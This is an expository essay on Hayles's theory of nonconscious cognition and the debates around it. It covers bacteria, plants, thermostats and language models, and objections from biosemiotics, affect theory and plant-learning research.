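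In the 2018 dialogue (Hayles and Sampson), Hayles says that survival is the most basic level of meaning for living things. She draws on the biologist Jesper Hoffmeyer, who applied Charles Sanders Peirce's theory of signs to organisms. For Peirce, a sign stands for an object and produces an "interpretant". In the bacterium's case, the sign is the sugar that touches its receptors, the object is the richer food ahead, and the interpretant is the decision to keep swimming. Hayles describes the interpretant as the "someone" for whom signs have meaning. This description is unfortunate, since Peirce generally used the term for the effect of a sign, and a "someone" who already finds things meaningful would make the definition circular again.

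Defining interpretation in terms of survival also allows for error, which any account of interpretation must do. *E. coli*, for example, can mistake a chemical for food. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that it swims towards certain chemicals that it cannot digest but that resemble sugars it can.

This answer does not apply to machines. A trading program that loses money does not suffer for it and does nothing to preserve itself. The firm may delete the program, which is a kind of selection, but the loss matters to the firm, not to the program. So either the meaning of the program's information belongs to the people who use it, or machines need a different account of meaning. The 2017 definition does not settle which. Hayles returned to the problem in *Can computers create meaning* (2019), where she derives artificial cognition from the signs and meanings of living things.

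Hayles could avoid the circularity by using a phrase from the abstract of her 2016 article, which describes the lowest level of cognition as "using information to make choices within contexts". The phrase contains neither of the troublesome words, but whether something is cognitive would then depend almost entirely on what counts as a choice.

### The tree and the river

If a tree's programmed response is a choice, it is not obvious why a river's splitting at a fork is not one. The shape of the land determines how much water goes each way, just as the tree's genes and surroundings determine which way it bends, and neither could have done anything else in the same conditions.

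Hayles cannot simply reply that the river has no program, because a genetic program is also chemical. Her 2014 essay makes the difficulty worse by treating Lem's stream, in which barriers sort rocks, as a model of cognition, even though those barriers are as physical as a riverbank.

A better reply is that a plant can respond to one thing as a sign of another, whereas the land and gravity move the river directly. Green leaves absorb red light but reflect much of the "far-red" light at the edge of human vision, so a higher proportion of far-red light usually means that neighbours are close and may soon shade the plant. Many plants respond by growing taller. An experimenter with a far-red lamp can produce the same growth when there are no neighbours. The plant has then made a mistake, because this response spread by helping earlier plants to reach the light, whereas a river that takes the left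 channel has not got anything right or wrong.

This preserves the distinction between the tree and the river, but the tree now differs because its response has a function and can fail to serve it, rather than because it has a choice between alternatives. Hayles puts choice at the centre of her theory, yet the distinction here depends mostly on the idea of function.

Very simple devices also pass the new test. A thermostat has a function, responds to information and makes mistakes when someone puts a candle under it. Hayles can accept this, since she places simple programs at the low end of her spectrum. A mousetrap is harder for her to accept. It responds to pressure as a sign of a mouse, and it makes a mistake when a falling pencil sets it off. Hayles could exclude it by requiring more than one kind of response, or some ability to adjust, but the 2017 definition includes neither condition.

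## Objections and revisions, 2018 to 2026

Hayles's definition of a cognizer looks too broad if it includes a mousetrap, but the media theorist Tony Sampson thinks it is too narrow. He works in affect theory, which studies how bodies act on one another through feelings and sensations that come before conscious thought. Like Hayles, he wants to stop treating the conscious human mind as central, but he doubts that a theory of cognition can achieve this.

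Sampson (2020), in *Affect, Cognition and the Neurosciences*, calls Hayles's model "neurocentric". Hayles starts from Damasio's account of the human brain and then looks for similar abilities in plants and computers. The similarity she finds is that they all process information, so anything that does not process information becomes passive material. Sampson would rather include such things. In his 2018 dialogue with Hayles (Hayles and Sampson), he gives the example of a storm that changes direction because human technology has warmed the sea, and suggests that we might see this as a "nonintentional" decision.

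Sampson's later chapter, *Nonconscious Affect*, bases the objection on the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who refused to divide nature into minds that experience and matter that does not. For Whitehead, experience belongs to events, and human consciousness has only a small part in them. Even a stone warming in the sun feels something, in his very broad sense of the word. Sampson concludes that the real "unthought" is experience outside thought altogether, whereas Hayles's version remains inside a cognizer.

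In the dialogue, Hayles replied that her theory does not leave out feeling, because she counts affective responses as a form of cognition. She gave two reasons for keeping cognition at the centre. First, nobody can explain what an organism does without mentioning choice, whereas engineers can explain what rocks and water do by adding up the forces on them. Second, computers have no emotions, so a theory built on affect can explain little about how people and computers work together. She attributed the disagreement to different goals, and compared it to a speedboat designer's choice between speed and stability.

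Hayles's point about forces is a good one. Like the river at a fork, a storm cannot get anything wrong, so calling its change of course a decision adds nothing to the meteorology. Her point about computers is harder to reconcile with her theory. If affect is part of cognition and computers have none, they lack part of human nonconscious cognition, and the two are less alike than she suggests. Sampson made much the same point when he said that computers read emotions but do not feel them.

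Hayles also told Sampson that computers "develop intentions of their own all the time". Her example was Dragon Dictate, a dictation program that adapts to its user's pronunciation from the user's corrections. She said the program's intention is to produce an accurate text. The obvious reply is that the intention belongs to the programmers.

### Can only living things make meaning?

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon and the literary scholar Wendy Wheeler make that reply about computers in general. Both write on biosemiotics, the study of signs in living things, from which Hayles takes many of her ideas. Hayles (2019), in *Can Computers Create Meanings*, sets out their case and tries to answer it.

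Deacon starts from constraints, which are limits on what a system can do. In most physical processes they tend to disappear, as when cream spreads through coffee. In self-organising systems, such as the great storm on Jupiter, constraints build up and produce a lasting pattern. In a living cell they also preserve one another. The membrane, for example, holds in the chemicals that rebuild it. The cell now has a goal, to stay alive, and it can respond to something present as a sign of something absent. A deciduous tree withdraws its sap and drops its leaves when the temperature falls in autumn, because for the tree the cold is a sign of winter.

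On this account, computers do not make meaning. An organism generates its own constraints, whereas a computer only passes along those that people impose on it. Wheeler adds that a computer without a human-written program is inert metal and plastic, and that no machine has a feeling body or any choice about its inputs.

Hayles calls this reasoning "biologism" because it applies to computers the conditions that hold for living things. She argues that organisms had to be autonomous for life to arise, but computers can evolve through their partnership with people. In computers, design and purpose take the place of survival and reproduction. Computers also develop in the opposite order: organisms faced an uncertain world from the start and only humans arrived at abstract symbols, whereas computers begin with symbolic logic in their circuits and have to build up to flexibility. Hayles accepts that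 the circuits choose nothing, but she finds interpretation at a higher level, in programs that feed their results back in as inputs or use random values.

One of Hayles's arguments against Deacon does not answer his point. Deacon had written that a computation produces only a rearrangement of matter and energy in the device. Hayles replies that all 7.4 billion people then alive would arguably have to work full time to match what computers do. That shows how useful computers are, but a crane also does the work of many people, and nobody concludes that its movements have meaning for the crane.

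Hayles's main argument uses Wheeler's own idea that "meaning is always a kind of doing". If the meaning of a sign lies in the changes it causes, then a computer achieves meaning when it reads data, calculates and acts on the result. Hayles combines this with the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of an umwelt, the world as a particular organism can sense and make sense of it. A tick's umwelt includes the smell and warmth of a passing mammal, but not its colour. Hayles suggests that a computer's umwelt consists of the functions and procedures that serve its purposes. The computer's internal clock gives it the time, and it has information about the layers of its own code and perhaps about a virus it can delete.

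Hayles uses the umwelt to answer the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" argument. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People pass Chinese characters through a slot, and he follows the rules to put together replies so good that they think he knows the language. Searle concluded that a computer, like the man, does not understand the symbols it handles. Hayles objects that putting a man in the room makes human understanding the only kind that counts. She would ask what information exists anywhere in the whole system. For example, she can wake within a minute or two of a time she has chosen. She cannot be consciously counting while asleep, so the information must be somewhere in her body.

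This changes Searle's question, which was whether the symbols mean anything to the machine. A computer's information about its own clock has no bearing on whether the character for "rain" is connected to rain. Hayles's better example is a robotic system for docking with a satellite. It estimates the satellite's position from camera images, builds a description of the scene and plans its approach. Its internal states are about something outside it, and if they are wrong, it misses the satellite.

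Such meanings could be the machine's own even though people wrote its program, just as bacteria's aims are their own even though natural selection produced them. Wheeler gives a better reason to doubt that they are, arguing that a meaningful relation has a value for the organism that experiences it. Hayles keeps the "doing" in her account but leaves out this value. When the docking system fails, only its users lose, as with the trading program. Her reply therefore shows that computers can hold information about the world and get it wrong by standards that people set, which is enough for meaning within a partnership but not for meanings of the computer's own.

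### Five criteria for cognition

Hayles has also tightened the definition itself. Hayles (2025), in *Bacteria to AI*, develops an "integrated cognitive framework" that covers life from bacteria to humans, along with some forms of AI. In the related essay *Modes of Cognition*, she lists five criteria that an organism's behaviour must meet to count as cognitive, and abbreviates them to SIRAL:

- *Sensing.* The organism receives information from its surroundings.
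- *Interpreting.* It selects among options, so it can be wrong.
- *Responding flexibly.* Its behaviour can vary with the situation. Tree frog embryos can hatch early when a snake attacks, and the biologist Karen Warkentin saw some burst out of eggs that were already in a snake's mouth.
- *Anticipating.* It prepares for what has not happened yet. The Cornish mallow turns its leaves to face the place where the sun will rise, and keeps doing so for a few days even without sunlight.
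- *Learning.* Its earlier experiences change its behaviour.

Hayles added the criteria to separate cognition from adaptation, by which she means an inflexible, automatic response that has evolved. She also wanted to exclude homeostatic devices, which keep something steady through automatic feedback alone. An ordinary thermostat is one of these. The criteria give different results from the 2017 definition in several cases:

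| Case | 2017 definition | SIRAL |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Passes, at the low end | Fails: automatic, and does not learn |
| Tree bending towards light | Passes | Doubtful: no clear sign of learning |
| Frogs without brains | Pass, if they interpret | Fail, according to Hayles |
| *E. coli* | Passes | Doubtful: its anticipation evolved |
| Large language model | Passes | Passes, if text counts as surroundings |

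In 1853, the physiologist Eduard Pflüger removed frogs' brains and put acid-soaked paper on their bellies. A frog would try to wipe the acid away with one leg, and when Pflüger cut off that leg, it used the other. Hayles says that the frogs sensed and interpreted the acid, but that their response was not cognitive because it was inflexible and showed no anticipation or learning.

This verdict does not fit her own criteria well. If interpreting means selecting among options, a frog that interprets cannot be wholly inflexible. Switching legs also looks like a flexible response, and Pflüger himself took it as evidence that the spinal cord was conscious. The experiment, as she describes it, also did not test whether the frogs could learn.

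*E. coli* is a harder case for Hayles's theory. Yitzhak Pilpel's team at the Weizmann Institute gave the bacteria lactose followed by another sugar, maltose. Over several generations, the bacteria evolved to switch on their maltose-digesting genes as soon as they met lactose. Maltose did not switch on the lactose genes, and when maltose stopped following lactose, later generations lost the response. Hayles compares this with Pavlov's dogs, which learned to expect food when a bell rang, but she grants that the change was genetic and so still counts as adaptation. No single bacterium had learned the response, and the population changed because bacteria that had it did better than those without it.

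Yet Hayles also writes in her book that "all biological life forms have cognitive capabilities" (quoted in Larsen's 2026 review, also titled *Bacteria to AI*). She can require learning and still include all life only if every organism learns. She sometimes speaks of what a species learns over evolutionary time, but if that counts, every adaptation counts as learning, and SIRAL no longer excludes adaptations. She could instead treat the five criteria as a scale on which bacteria score low, which would fit her phrase "minimally cognitive", but she presents them as requirements.

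Some newer thermostats make the problem worse. They record when a household gets up and start heating the house beforehand, so they sense, anticipate and learn from experience. By these criteria, they have a better claim to cognition than a bacterium does. Hayles would do better to treat learning as a sign of more advanced cognition, not a requirement for cognition, but she would then need another reason to exclude the ordinary thermostat.

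### The pea plants

The learning criterion could also exclude plants, and Hayles relies on experiments by the biologist Monica Gagliano to show that they meet it. In one, Gagliano's team repeatedly dropped potted *Mimosa* plants, which fold their leaves when disturbed. The plants gradually stopped folding them. They learned faster in dim light, where folding does them more harm, and still ignored the drop after being left alone for a month. This is habituation, a simple kind of learning in which an organism stops responding to something harmless.

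Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, looked for associative learning, the more advanced kind that Pavlov found in dogs. They trained young pea plants for three days in Y-shaped mazes with fans and lights at the top. The wind always came before the light, from the same arm as the light for some plants and from the opposite arm for others. When the plants then had to grow into one arm or the other, the fans alone influenced which arm trained plants grew into, but not untrained ones.

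Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with a larger sample and did not find the effect. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, replied that Markel's method was unsuitable for testing this kind of learning. Hayles reports their reply in a note and explains that the lighting was different, so the light no longer played the role that food did in Pavlov's experiments. She does not mention Markel's answer, published the same day as *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'* (2020), which compared the two set-ups and argued that the differences could not explain the failure to find the effect.

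According to *Debunking a myth*, a critical review of claims about plant consciousness, a survey of older research, mostly from the 1960s, found some positive results for associative learning in plants, but nobody had replicated any of them. So the pea experiment is weak evidence. If the *Mimosa* result holds up, it would satisfy Hayles's criterion, but only for *Mimosa*. A tree that bends towards the light may be doing what it would have done without any earlier experience.

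### Language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Hayles argues that they are cognitive but not conscious in the human sense. She thinks they have a kind of awareness, but it is so different from ours that she prefers not to call it consciousness. Their environment is "conceptual", because it consists of what they have built up from their training text. They interpret it through networks of correlations, and their answers vary even to the same prompt. They can anticipate people's reactions, for example by working out where someone will look for glasses that a friend has moved. They also learn, because they acquire their command of language through training.

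In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues argued that text from a large language model has only the meaning that readers project onto it. Hayles takes them to assume that words get their meaning from contact with real things. She answers that words also get meaning from other words, or dictionaries would be useless. On her account, a model that encodes how "king" relates to "queen" has picked up something about human society, even without contact with real kings.

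In October 2024, Hayles tested ChatGPT 3.5 on *The Figure in the Carpet*, Henry James's story about a critic who never discovers the secret of a novelist's work. In one session the program mixed up the characters' names, but in another it produced an account of selfhood in the story that she would have given an A. That account is weak evidence of original interpretation, because critics have written about the story for more than a century and the program may have drawn on their work. It is better evidence against the idea that the program merely strings likely words together, since a good answer has to stay coherent across several paragraphs.

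The learning criterion is harder to apply than Hayles suggests. Developers usually finish training a model before the public uses it, and she notes that the ChatGPT she used retained nothing from a session after it ended. The model has therefore done most of its learning before it answers a question. A sceptic could say that training resembles the evolution of *E. coli*, which she counts as adaptation. She could reply that training changes a single network, whereas evolution replaces one generation of bacteria with another.

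Her claim that language models cannot sense the physical world needs updating. Many models now take in images and sound as well as text, and some control robots and see the results of their actions through the robots' cameras. These models have some of the contact with the physical world that Bender and colleagues found missing. But they still have no life to lose, so the doubt about the docking system applies to them too.

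### Where people and machines meet

John Cayley, a poet who writes programs that generate text, thinks that Hayles's concept of cognitive assemblages fails where a person meets a machine. She describes meanings as circulating between the two, but Cayley replies that a computer handles only formal patterns, which become language when somebody reads them. One of his programs prints 256 words picked more or less at random from its own code. The words give him ideas, but nothing from his reading goes back into the program. He prefers to call the relationship "codependency", because the writer needs the program's output and the output needs a reader.

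The objection works well for that program but less well for a chatbot, because the reader's reply becomes part of the model's next input and changes what it writes. Cayley answers that the model only breaks the reply into fragments and relates them to stored data, without connecting anything to meaning. This is close to Searle's conclusion, and anyone who rejects Searle will want a further argument for it. Cayley is right, though, that only text passes between the person and the machine, and that each does something different with it. Hayles can accept this much, since she says the umwelten of people and computers overlap but never coincide.

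Dodig-Crnkovic (2026), in *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, extends cognition to all living things but no further. She defines it as the process by which an organism acquires, transforms, stores and uses information to regulate its behaviour and its interactions with its environment. Bacteria, fungi and plants all qualify. Metals that return to an earlier shape and gels that store information have at most "proto-cognition", because they do not maintain themselves and nothing is good or bad for them. She believes learning goes back to the beginning of life, but she makes it part of her definition of intelligence, not cognition, so a bacterium can count as cognitive without separate evidence that it learns.

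Her framework makes predictions that biologists can test. Some flatworms can regrow a whole body from a small fragment. If cognition depends on how the whole organism is organised, disrupting electrical signals between cells should spoil this regrowth even when signalling within each area still works. Dodig-Crnkovic cites experiments that fit this prediction, but a biologist could accept the results and still call the process physiology. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* describes the same dispute in plant research, where the two sides largely agree about the evidence but disagree about whether to call the plants' behaviour cognition.

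Limiting cognition to living things gives a clear account of why signs matter to a cognizer, which is the weakest point in Hayles's account of computers. However, Hayles's wider use of "cognition" captures what a language model has in common with a lawyer when both find the same contradiction between two clauses in a contract. Dodig-Crnkovic can call what the model does computation, but in her sense living cells compute too, so the term doesn't identify this similarity.
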